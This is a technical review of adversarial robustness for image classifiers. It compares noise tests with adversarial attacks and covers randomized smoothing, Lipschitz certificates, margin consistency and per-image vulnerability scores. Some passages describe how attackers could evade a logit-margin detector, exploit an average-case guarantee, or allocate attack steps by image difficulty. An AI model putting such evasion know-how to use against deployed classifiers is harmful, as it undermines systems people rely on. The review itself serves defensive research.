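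A few images failed even when the noise was no larger than the attack, probably because of the spacing of the steps in the search for attacks. If the recorded attacks had been the shortest possible, noise within their length could not have caused errors, whatever the shape of the boundary. But with 256 steps between 0 and 5, the shortest attack the search could record was about 0.02. An image 0.001 from the boundary would get a recorded attack 20 times too long, and noise of that size would easily cause an error. The traffic sign results fit this explanation. One of the five two-class problems had much shorter attacks than the rest, averaging 0.24 for test images, and it was the only one in which noise of the attack's own size caused errors on any test images (1.84 per cent).

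Curved boundaries could also have contributed. Sutton and colleagues extend their result to boundaries that tilt, provided the tilt has a limit. Suppose the boundary can come closer by at most L for each unit of sideways movement. Noise of radius δ can then meet it up to Lδ sooner, and for a single image the limit on the noise error rate becomes

½(1 − (ε/δ − L)²)^(n/2)

as long as L is smaller than ε/δ. At ten times the distance to the boundary, a flat boundary allows a noise error rate of at most 10⁻⁷. A tilt of one in 20 raises that limit to about 1 per cent, and a tilt of one in ten removes it. The noise error rate would come near the raised limit only if the boundary leaned towards the image on most sides, so a slight tilt does not guarantee many errors. But it does mean that the tiny probabilities in the table depend on boundaries being very flat indeed.

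The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Paiton and colleagues found less curvature in random directions than in the directions an attack finds, which is some evidence for the long-attack explanation. Running an iterative attack on the same images would test it directly. If the recorded lengths shrank by the factors above, long attacks would be enough to explain the excess.

### When noise does reveal the danger

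Sutton and colleagues built a simple model to show that a whole dataset can behave this way, since the theorem covers only a single image. Each class consists of random points in a ball of radius 1. The two balls overlap almost completely, with their centres only 2ε apart. The classifier's boundary runs midway between them. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so nearly every point is about ε from the boundary.

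With ε = 0.05 and as many dimensions as the ImageNet networks have inputs, the theorems give an error rate below 10⁻⁸⁰. A change of size 0.1 can still flip the label of practically any point, while random noise of radius 1, ten times larger, flips a label with probability below 10⁻²⁰. The attack is easy to compute because the gradient points straight at the boundary. In high dimensions, a change that moves one point well past the boundary also flips most other points of the same class.

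They then changed the model so that the difference between noise and attack disappeared. Each class now fills half a ball, and the two flat faces touch along the boundary. The classifier still makes no errors. Most of the volume of each half-ball lies very close to its flat face, and a typical point's distance from the boundary shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. The noise's component towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so the share of noisy copies that cross does not fall to zero as n grows. For noise of radius 1, the share approaches one quarter, because the noise points towards the boundary half the time and goes far enough to cross it in half of those cases.

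Moving the half-balls slightly apart makes these errors vanish again as the number of dimensions grows. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the margin between the classes keeps random tests from detecting the danger. The ratio of noise to attack size explains both cases more simply. With the faces touching and 150,528 dimensions, the median point lies 0.0017 from the boundary, so noise of radius 1 is nearly 600 times the size of the attack. If each face is 0.05 from the boundary, the ratio falls to about 20, far below the 167 at which errors reach 1 per cent. An attacker still needs only a change of about 0.05. A developer who widened a model's margins this much would see its noise errors disappear and might wrongly conclude that the model was now safe.

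### Training on noisy images

Sutton and colleagues also tried training CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images as a defence. The heaviest noise shifted each number in an image by up to 1. It reduced test accuracy by 5 to 21 percentage points in the nine two-class problems they report, and 62 to 99 per cent of the images that the networks still labelled correctly remained vulnerable to attack.

Training with the lightest noise, up to 0.1 per number, reduced accuracy only slightly, but the average attack became shorter in all nine problems. For aeroplanes against cars, it fell from 1.25 to 0.69. This seems to contradict Ford and colleagues, who found that errors were farther from the inputs in noise-trained networks than in ordinary ones. The weak attack may be responsible here too. If training on noise makes the gradient a better guide to the boundary, the recorded attacks can get shorter even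 while the boundary moves away. The lengths of such attacks are therefore a poor basis for comparing networks trained in different ways.

### A guarantee from majority voting

Sutton and colleagues also criticize methods that use noise to certify robustness, including the one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). They argue that these methods may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because finding even one noisy copy that changes the label can take that many.

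Randomized smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies and does not search for errors in the original classifier. Suppose the noise has σ = 0.25 and the classifier labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a photograph "stop sign". If an attacker alters the photograph by 0.3, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts by 0.3. The total noise across all pixels is far larger than the alteration, so the old and new distributions overlap heavily, which limits how far the vote for "stop sign" can fall.

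Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far. Among all classifiers that give "stop sign" 99 per cent of the votes around the original photograph, they looked for the one that gives it the fewest votes around the altered one. The worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If p is the original vote share, the share after a change of size r is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

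In the example, this is still 87 per cent after a change of 0.3. It stays above one half as long as r is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 0.58 here, so "stop sign" must win within that radius. When the runner-up class has a known share q, the guaranteed radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because beyond it some classifier with the same shares would change its answer.

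Here a flat boundary is the worst case rather than an assumption, so the guarantee holds for any network, but it applies to the vote. Suppose the original network mislabels a thin sliver of images 0.1 away from the photograph. An attacker who moves the photograph into the sliver fools the network but doesn't change the vote, because hardly any noisy copies land in the sliver, even when the altered photograph sits in the middle of it. A noise test would miss the sliver for the same reason. If the original classifier's boundary is flat everywhere, the guarantee also applies to that classifier, because voting gives the same answers and the guaranteed radius equals the exact distance to the boundary.

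Sutton and colleagues are therefore right to criticize noise as a way of finding a network's adversarial examples, but their criticism does not invalidate this certificate. The certificate needs evidence that the losing classes get few votes, so its best possible result is a run with no failing copies. Its formula also does not include the number of dimensions. Theorem 1 gives exponentially small probabilities when the noise radius stays fixed as the dimensions increase, but the length of Gaussian noise with a fixed σ grows as √n, and the share of copies beyond a flat boundary at a given distance stays the same. At σ = 0.25, the noise on an ImageNet picture typically has a length of 97.

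### What the guarantee costs

The vote share has to be estimated from a finite number of copies, which takes a lot of computation. Even if every copy gets the same label, the true share could be slightly below 100 per cent. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the largest radius that 100 unanimous copies can guarantee is 1.5σ. With 1,000 copies it is 2.5σ, with 10,000 it is 3.2σ and with 100,000 it is 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. The number of copies needed grows exponentially with the square of the radius measured in units of σ, not with the number of pixels.

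A larger σ would extend the radius more easily, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images, which an ordinary network has never seen. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the vote was correct for 67 per cent of test images when nobody attacked, and it was correct and guaranteed within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent. For a radius of 3 the best choice was σ = 1, which gave 44 per cent correct and 12 per cent guaranteed.

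Certifying an image with 100,000 noisy copies took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a single graphics card. Taking a vote among 100 copies without computing a radius took only 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet image, but the method gave no answer for 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1 per cent. An attacker can make the vote nearly tied, which forces the system to abstain without producing a wrong label.

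### Certification by 2026

The main complaint about randomized smoothing is still the amount of computation it needs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, say it usually requires tens of thousands of noisy runs per image. They replaced sampling in the space of images with a calculation in the space of class probabilities, which has far fewer dimensions. This cut the computation per image nearly tenfold, and by up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4. Their method also removed the need to train on noisy images and gave stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

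*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes a method that reduces the number of runs further but gives a weaker guarantee. It calibrates a quick test on a sample of unlabelled images so that wrong approvals, in which an altered image's label has flipped, occur in at most 5 per cent of cases on average over future images. For an ImageNet network and a radius of 0.14, smoothing with 2,000 runs per image certified 70.1 per cent of images. The quick test approved 56.1 per cent with 51 runs per image, 50 of which were for the vote itself. Using the full certificate only on images the quick test rejected raised the combined share of approved and certified images to 72.4 per cent, with an average of 829 runs per image.

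The 5 per cent is an average over images, so the guarantee does not hold for any particular image or class. This may be acceptable if attackers cannot choose which images to alter. An attacker who can choose could look for images on which the quick test fails, and against that attacker the average offers much less protection than a certificate for each image.

Other researchers limit how fast the network's scores can change instead of using noise. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Each layer has a known Lipschitz constant, usually 1, and the product of these constants is an upper bound for the whole network. The guaranteed Euclidean radius is the logit margin divided by the product of √2 and that bound, and computing it takes one run of the network. The network has to be built and trained for this purpose, because on an ordinary network the bound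 greatly overestimates how fast the scores can change, and the radius, though valid, is so small that it is nearly useless.

For years these networks were small and did badly on ImageNet. In the same comparison at a radius of 0.14, a one-run method from 2023 reached 35.0 per cent certified accuracy, against 56.1 per cent for smoothing, though on a different type of network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built versions with one to two billion adjustable weights, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. Their layers rotate or shift the data without stretching them, which keeps the limit on how fast the scores can change close to the true rate. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy on ImageNet was up to 8 per cent higher than for earlier networks of this kind, and larger models kept doing better.

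*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares smoothing with the Lipschitz limit on a single network that labels every pixel of a photograph, which removes differences in accuracy between models. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies before its certificates beat those from the Lipschitz limit, and that made it about 2,000 times slower on small photographs of pets.

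Both kinds of certificate show that a label is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that the model will stay wrong throughout the surrounding region.

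## Scoring individual images by how easily they can be attacked

Certifying a single image requires either running the network on thousands of noisy copies of it or using a network built for certification. Someone who only wants to know which images are most vulnerable could instead use a score that is quick to compute and ranks the images in roughly the right order. Such a score would naturally use the logit margin and how quickly that margin can shrink as the image changes.

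### Margin divided by slope

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) proves a version of the guarantee in which dividing the logit margin by a limit on how fast it can shrink gives a safe radius. The limit applies to the gaps between the correct class's logit and those of its rivals, rather than to each logit separately. For example, if brightening a picture raises the logits for "stop sign" and "speed limit" by 5 each, the gap between them stays the same. Limiting each logit separately also gives a guarantee, but it has to allow for one logit falling while the other rises, which halves the radius.

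Neither the margin nor the slope can rank images by itself, as three invented images show:

| Image | Logit margin | Fastest shrinkage per unit of change | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 40 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 |

A has the widest margin and C has the gentlest slope, but B has the largest guaranteed radius. The radius equals the true distance to the boundary only if the margin shrinks at its fastest rate all the way there.

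Some scores contain only one of the two ingredients. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) measures how much the outputs of selected neurons change when the input changes slightly, and rates an input as more robust when those outputs change less. A score like this leaves out the margin, so it could rate C as the safest of the three.

Bounding the slope over a whole region is hard, so scores that need little compute usually use the slope at the image. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) does this for networks that first score an image on human-readable concepts and then classify it from those scores. It defines an image's attackability as the reciprocal of the smallest change in concept scores that flips the prediction. If the final stage is linear, the slope is the same everywhere and the calculation is exact. For curved final stages, the paper uses the slope at the starting point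 and calls the result a conservative lower bound. The result is a lower bound only if the margin never shrinks faster farther from the starting point. For example, a margin of 2 and a slope of 10 give an estimate of 0.2, but if the slope steepens to 15 halfway there, the prediction flips at about 0.17.

### A confident point on a steep slope

The theorem by Asante and colleagues on confidence and local instability rests on a very simple classifier. Pick a point x₀ and a direction u of length 1. The classifier has two classes, with logits

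f₁(z) = A − n⟨z − x₀, u⟩ and f₂(z) = 0

The term in angle brackets is how far z lies from x₀ in the direction u. At x₀ that distance is zero, so the logit margin is A and the loss is log(1 + e^−A). Moving a distance t in the direction u lowers the first logit by nt, so the local Lipschitz constant is at least n. We can choose A and n separately, so we can make the margin as large, the loss as small and the slope as steep as we like.

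The boundary lies at a distance of A/n from x₀. With A = 10, the loss at x₀ is only 0.00005, and the boundary is 1 away if n is 10 but 0.01 away if n is 1,000. The theorem does not restrict this ratio, so with A fixed, increasing n can bring an adversarial example arbitrarily close to x₀ without changing the margin or the loss there.

A score computed only at x₀ can still detect the instability in this construction if it uses the gradient. The slope is n everywhere, so dividing the margin by the gradient gives the exact distance to the boundary. Asante and colleagues list gradients among the point-wise measures that can miss local instability, but their proof covers only margin and loss. For the gradient to miss it too, a classifier would have to be flat at the point and steep nearby. For example, the logit could stay at 10 for the first 0.005 and then fall by 4,000 per unit, which would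 put the boundary 0.0075 away.

In this classifier, the logit margin also ranks every point correctly, because the margin is always n times the distance to the boundary. A steep slope does not affect the ranking as long as it is equally steep at every point.

### When the logit margin is enough

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if ranking points by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a perfect cut-off to exist at every attack size.

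The input margin and the logit margin must rank images in the same order for a logit-margin cut-off to always separate vulnerable images from safe ones. For example, suppose one image has an input margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 3, while another has 0.04 and 2. An attack of size 0.03 can succeed on the first image but not on the second. Any cut-off high enough to flag the first image also flags the second, so no cut-off gets both right. If the two orders agree, the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin works as the cut-off, because every vulnerable image has a logit margin at or below it and every safe image has one above it.

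A low Lipschitz constant does not guarantee this agreement. If the logit margin can grow by at most 10 per unit of distance from the boundary, an image 0.1 away can have a margin of up to 1, and an image 0.2 away can have a margin of up to 2. Margins of 0.9 and 0.5 are within these limits, but ranking the images by margin would wrongly place the first image farther from the boundary than the second.

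Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the logit margin would track an image's distance to the decision boundary if the layers before the last one stretched distances by about the same factor around every image, at least in the direction of the boundary. The last layer of a typical classifier is linear, so the distance to the boundary can be calculated exactly in the space of features, the numbers that the earlier layers pass to it. For two classes, this distance is the gap between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. That length is similar for all pairs of classes in the tested models, and using the exact distance instead of the logit margin made little difference. The researchers found correlations that fit this explanation but do not prove it.

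### The test on adversarially trained models

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained models, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For each of the 10,000 test images, they ran an attack that looks for the closest point the model labels differently, with no limit on the size of the change. They used the distance it found as the input margin and counted an image as vulnerable if that distance was at most 8/255 in the maximum norm.

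Such distances are only upper bounds, so the researchers checked them against AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. The two methods' estimates of robust accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

The last column of the table uses a cut-off that catches 95 per cent of the vulnerable images.

| Models and score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | Safe images wrongly flagged |
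|---|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 models, logit margin | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 models, logit margin | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| DI0 (CIFAR-10), logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| DI0, learned score | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| XU80 (CIFAR-10), logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| XU80, learned score | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The paper's text gives the highest correlation as 0.86. A Kendall correlation of 0.75 means the two margins rank about seven in eight pairs of images in the same order. This is a very good result for a score that needs only one run of the model, and Ngnawé and colleagues report that it extends to ImageNet and to models trained to resist Euclidean changes.

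It is less impressive as a safety check. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 images are vulnerable and that the model is one of the best in the table. A cut-off that catches 4,750 of the vulnerable images also flags about 600 safe ones and misses 250 that an attacker could use.

The two models that fail, DI0 and XU80, were both trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. Such methods might push the decision boundary away from an image without widening its logit margin in proportion, but Ngnawé and colleagues did not test this explanation. Low robust accuracy does not explain the failures. XU80 has the third-highest robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models, at 64 per cent, while a CIFAR-100 model with a robust accuracy of only 19 per cent has a correlation of 0.83. A developer therefore has to measure margin consistency for each model, which means attacking a sample of images at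 least once.

For these two models, the researchers trained a small network to predict the input margin from the features. They used 5,000 training images whose margins they had measured by attack, and held back 1,000 of them for validation. The improvement in the table shows that the features contained information about vulnerability that the logit margin had lost. The learned score for DI0 still wrongly flags half of the safe images.

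An attacker who knows about the score could also try to evade it. Ngnawé and colleagues found that their adversarial examples had tiny logit margins and would have been flagged. In one model, 99 per cent of them had margins below about 0.04, against a cut-off of 8.35. But the attack was designed to find the closest point with a different label, so its examples ended up at the boundary, where the margin is close to zero. An attacker with some of the allowance left could push the image further into the wrong class until its margin exceeded the cut-off. Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs for later work.

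### Ordinary models, where nearly every image is vulnerable

Ngnawé and colleagues left out models without adversarial training because all images lie close to the boundary in those models. Asante and colleagues measured 0.00 per cent accuracy under attack for ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models at the same limit of 8/255. At that accuracy, a rule that flags every image as vulnerable is always right, so no score can improve on it. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies margin consistency to images of lung tissue, also states that the input margin has no interpretive value in such models.

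*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* describes a detector that rejects an input if its logit margin is small compared with an estimate of the local slope. One version of the detector, set to catch attacks of Euclidean size up to 0.5, rejected 93.6 per cent of unaltered images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. On an adversarially trained network, it rejected 32.2 per cent and still caught at least 99 per cent of attacks.

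Images still differ in how small an attack is enough to fool an ordinary model, even if 8/255 is enough for all of them, so "no interpretive value" is too strong. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, found a strong ranking in an object detector fine-tuned on street scenes without adversarial training. The attacker tried to make the detector miss at least one pedestrian.

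Their score is again a margin divided by a slope, with a correction for curvature. The margin g is the logarithm of the detector's confidence in a pedestrian minus the logarithm of its detection threshold. The slope b is the steepest rate at which g falls, and the curvature κ describes how that rate changes along the way. The estimated distance at which the pedestrian vanishes is

2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

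If g = 2 and b = 10, the estimate without curvature is 0.2. It rises to 0.28 if the slope levels off (κ = 20) and falls to 0.17 if the slope steepens (κ = −20). An image with several pedestrians gets the smallest of their estimates, since the attack succeeds if the model misses any one of them.

Xu and colleagues then ran two gradient-based attacks and recorded the step at which each first succeeded. For projected gradient descent, the rank correlation between the score and the number of steps was 0.975 on one set of street scenes and 0.922 on the other. For the second attack, which had a different objective, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701.

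The highest figures are less surprising given that the attack used a fixed step size of 0.005, so the number of steps roughly measures the distance travelled. The attack takes about 40 steps to reach a boundary 0.2 away if the gradient leads straight to it. The result therefore shows that the local slope and curvature predict the distance along the attack's path very well. The same images also tended to be hard for both attacks, which agreed on 71 and 80 per cent of the hardest fifth, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

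Attackers can use such a score too. Xu and colleagues used one to give difficult images more steps and easy images fewer. On the first set of scenes, this raised the success rate of projected gradient descent by 5.8 percentage points compared with assigning the same step allowances at random. On the second set, this method did slightly worse than giving every image the same number of steps.

### Counting the errors around an image

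All these scores estimate the distance to the nearest error. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, argue that this distance doesn't capture how common errors are near an image. For example, 99 per cent of the points near one image might keep its label, but only 1 per cent of those near another. Both images have adversarial examples nearby, so a test that only checks whether one exists treats them alike. Han and colleagues instead score an image by the share of its noisy copies that keep its predicted label. For a correctly classified image, this average-case robustness is one minus the noise error rate.

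They found that estimating the share by sampling took about 10,000 noisy copies per image, so they replaced the sampling with a linear approximation. For two classes and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the share is

Φ(margin / (σ × slope))

This is the flat-boundary formula again, with the distance calculated from the margin and the slope. If the slopes in the table of three invented images are constant, then at σ = 0.1, image A keeps its label in 97.7 per cent of copies, B in practically all of them and C in 84 per cent. The radius gives the same order, so with two classes and flat boundaries, average-case robustness adds no information about rank.

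With more than two classes, a noisy copy can cross several boundaries at once, so adding up the probabilities of crossing each one would count some copies more than once. Han and colleagues correct for this by using a bell curve with one dimension for each rival class, which accounts for the angles between the boundaries. Evaluating it still requires some sampling, but for CIFAR-10 the sampling is in 9 dimensions instead of the image's 3,072.

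The simplest estimator uses the slope at the image. The second averages the logits and slopes over a few noisy copies, which makes it more accurate when the noise is heavier. Five copies are usually enough. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on a graphics card, sampling took about 20 minutes, the simple estimator 2 seconds and the averaged one 6 seconds. The paper's text gives speed-ups of 35 and 17 times, which do not match these runtimes. Both estimators work best for light noise. The averaged one worked over a wider range of noise levels on models trained to have gentle slopes, because such models are closer to linear.

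A formula can also return error rates too low for sampling to confirm, such as image B's rate of one in several million. This helps in ranking very stable images. But the researchers checked their estimators against 10,000 samples, too few to show whether the linear approximation is still accurate when errors are that rare.

The lowest-scoring images tend to have neutral colours and an object that resembles its background, while the highest-scoring ones are bright, with strong contrast. This makes sense, since the same amount of noise hides more of a faint object than of a bold one. The scores also differed between classes. A CIFAR-10 network was much more stable on frogs than on aeroplanes.

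Han and colleagues also compared their average-case robustness score with the probability the network gives to its top class. They trained a small network to tell images with high scores from images with low ones, and it classified 92 per cent of test images correctly. The same type of network reached only 58 per cent when separating images with high and low top-class probability. They conclude that average-case robustness identifies vulnerable images better. The experiment shows that stability under noise is related to visible features of the image, while the network's confidence mostly isn't. The comparison included no attacks, so it does not show which score better predicts vulnerability to attack.

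### Does a larger error region help an attacker?

Han and colleagues say that the smaller the share of copies that keep the label, the easier it is to find a misclassified one. This follows directly for an attacker who tries changes at random, who needs 100 tries on average if 1 per cent of nearby points are misclassified and a million if one in a million is. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* defines the probability of a successful attack as the share of random changes that fool the model.

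Most attackers who can compute gradients don't search at random, and Han and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the search method also matters. For example, one image might have a single flat boundary 0.2 away, and another might have five boundaries, all 0.25 away and at right angles to one another. With noise of σ = 0.1, the first image has an error rate of 2.3 per cent and the second 3.1 per cent, so a random search is more likely to succeed on the second. But an attacker who follows the gradient and may change the image by at most 0.22 can succeed only on the first.

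A larger error region could still help a gradient-based attacker, because the gradient at the image does not always point to the nearest error and a search is more likely to run into a wide region than a thin one. Several error regions in different directions also give the attacker more targets. These advantages should shrink if the attacker uses a better search, for example one that restarts from several points. Size should matter more to attackers who see only the final label or who cannot control the change to the image exactly, such as when a camera photographs a sticker they printed.

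The available evidence suggests that, for gradient-based attacks, an image's distance from the boundary matters more than the size of the error region near it. The score of Xu and colleagues contains no measure of the region's size, yet it ranked images in almost the same order as the number of steps needed to attack them. The match was weaker for the attack with the different objective, so other factors may also matter. Ngnawé and colleagues note that two images can be equally far from the boundary but have different shares of errors around them, and leave open whether a model's features reveal this difference. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare images at the same distance from the boundary but with different error rates under noise, and count the steps that several attacks need.

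### What sampling the neighbourhood adds

A score based on altered copies of an image requires extra model runs, so it is worth using only if it adds information beyond the logit margin. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this for detecting wrong answers. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a slight rotation, blur or JPEG compression, and recorded whether the label changed and how much the confidence changed.

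They prove that a label can flip only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. The factor is √2 because the shortest change that closes a gap lowers one logit and raises the other equally. Lowering one by 1 and raising the other by 1, for example, closes a gap of 2 with a change of length √2. Stability under treatment can therefore add information beyond the margin only if the size of the logit change is informative in its own right. Among unaltered images with similar margins, that size separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. The combined stability score did worse than plain confidence in every family of models, and for one group of networks it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

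Asante and colleagues got a more favourable result when they used instability to choose training images. They attacked only 20 per cent of each batch, choosing the images whose logits changed most per unit of change in the pixels. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model was 38.5 per cent accurate under attack. Choosing by logit margin gave 31.9 per cent, about the same as choosing at random, and attacking every image gave 36.1 per cent. The instability score therefore found images that were useful to train on, but they weren't necessarily the most vulnerable, because training on an easily attacked image may do little to improve the model. The result doesn't contradict Kalita and Singh's, because they were predicting which answers would be wrong. Neither experiment tested whether local instability ranks images by input margin better than the logit margin does.

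### Choosing a cut-off with a known error rate

Some recent methods approve images using a score that takes little compute, and limit how often they wrongly approve one. Kalita and Singh apply their six treatments to a set of unlabelled images and multiply each image's largest logit change by √2. With 999 images and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the cut-off is the 950th smallest result. A new image passes if its logit margin is above the cut-off, which takes one run of the model to check. The probability that an image passes and one of the treatments flips its label is then at most 5 per cent, and this limit held in all 84 runs. In effect, the method replaces each image's own slope with a value that is high enough for most images. But it covers only those six treatments, and an attacker can choose a change unlike any of them.

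The quick test in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* covers deliberate changes within a chosen Euclidean radius. It adds noise to an image once and approves the image if the network's confidence is above a cut-off. The share of images it approves falls quickly as the radius grows. On an ImageNet network, it approved 46 per cent of images at a radius of 0.25 and 29 per cent at 0.5, while randomized smoothing certified 65 and 55 per cent.

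At a radius of 0.75, the paper lists no approvals for the quick test, while smoothing still certified 46 per cent. This follows from the method's formula. To keep the rate of wrong approvals under attack below 5 per cent at that radius, the rate on unattacked noisy images must be below about 0.08 per cent. With the 500 or fewer images used for calibration, the rule cannot establish a rate below about 0.2 per cent. A version that uses far more computation for calibration did approve some images at 0.75, but with a different network.

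## Flatness and gradient scores that can mislead

Many stability measures, like the logit margin divided by the slope, rely on derivatives at a single point. Some use the slope of the loss and others use its curvature. An image where the loss is flat can still be vulnerable, because the loss can rise steeply a short distance away, but these measures assume the image is safe.

### The first-order estimate

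For a small enough change to an image, the loss rises by roughly the slope times the size of the change. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use this to estimate the worst that an attacker can do with a change of size ε:

largest loss increase ≈ ε × size of the loss gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image. If the attack is limited by the Euclidean norm of the change to the image, the size of the gradient is its Euclidean norm. If the attack is limited by the maximum norm, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute slopes, because the attacker can shift every number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

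Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image is either 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every number by 0.005 in its harmful direction raises the loss by about 0.15. Shifting them in random directions instead typically changes the loss by only 0.003, because most of the contributions cancel.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of one design, using several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalty at different strengths. Regardless of training method, a network's average gradient size almost determined the share of images whose classification an attack could change. This is strong evidence that average gradient size can be used to compare the vulnerability of whole models, but the conditions were favourable. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.5 per cent of its range, about a sixth of the common limit of 8/255,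 and none of the training methods was designed to hide the gradients.

Gradient scores also depend on which images are used. As training continued, the average gradient shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, so a developer who measured gradients only on training images would have underestimated how vulnerable the model was on new images.

### Why vulnerability grows with image size

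A network starts training with random weights, and developers usually choose their scale so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. For a unit with d inputs, this means a typical weight of about 1/√d. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight changes the unit's output by about

ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d

Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies the input dimension d by 64, so the same shift per pixel has eight times the effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for a wide class of untrained deep networks, almost regardless of how their layers are arranged.

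The Euclidean slope of these networks does not depend on d. Vulnerability grows with d because a fixed shift per pixel amounts to a longer Euclidean distance in a larger image. A developer who compared only Euclidean slopes would see no difference between the two networks, even though the same shift per pixel is more likely to fool the one with larger images.

The theorem covers untrained networks, so the researchers also tested trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying neighbouring pixels, which added no information, and trained a separate network for each size. The sum of absolute slopes still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability increased with it, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, but also reduced accuracy.

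### Gradient masking

The first-order estimate can be far too low when a model is very confident. Take a two-class network with a logit margin of 3 that shrinks by 6 per unit of change to the image, so the decision boundary is 0.5 away. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Its slope at this image is 0.28, so the estimated increase on the way to the boundary is 0.14, while the true increase is 0.64.

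Multiplying both logits by ten leaves the boundary where it was but reduces the slope of the loss to about 6 × 10⁻¹². The estimated increase in loss is then practically zero, while the true increase is 0.69. With a factor of 100, the slope is too small for single-precision arithmetic, so the computer stores it as zero. An attack that follows this gradient cannot take its first step, even though a change of 0.5 would still reach the boundary.

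Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that do exist. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) applies the term to gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrongly directed, whether or not the developer intended this. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree, since a gradient can be partly useful.

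Gradient masking makes it risky to check a gradient score with a gradient-based attack. Masking lowers the score and also makes the attack fail, so the failed attack does not confirm the low score.

### The CLEVER score

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a robustness score that does not depend on any particular attack. The score is an image's logit margin divided by an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, and it is capped at the radius of the region in which that constant is estimated. With the true constant, the score would be a guaranteed safe radius.

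To estimate the constant, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around the image and measured the slope of the logit gap at each point. Because the steepest slope in a finite sample usually falls short of the true maximum, they fitted a distribution with an upper limit to the steepest slope from each batch and used the fitted limit as the constant. The distribution fitted well for nearly all images, but a good fit is weak evidence about steep regions that no sample reached.

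The scores often looked plausible. For attacks on ResNet-50 that aimed at a random class, the average score was 0.30 and the average successful attack had a Euclidean size of 0.65. But for Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, the score exceeded the size of a successful attack on 15 to 25 per cent of images, depending on the target class. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, this happened on at most 4 per cent of images. Weng and colleagues note that most of the excesses for Inception-v3 were fairly small.

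On a small CIFAR-10 network, with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.60, but the average size of a successful attack was only 0.26. A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of any successful attack, so the scores must have been wrong for many of these images. The network had no defence that could have masked its gradients.

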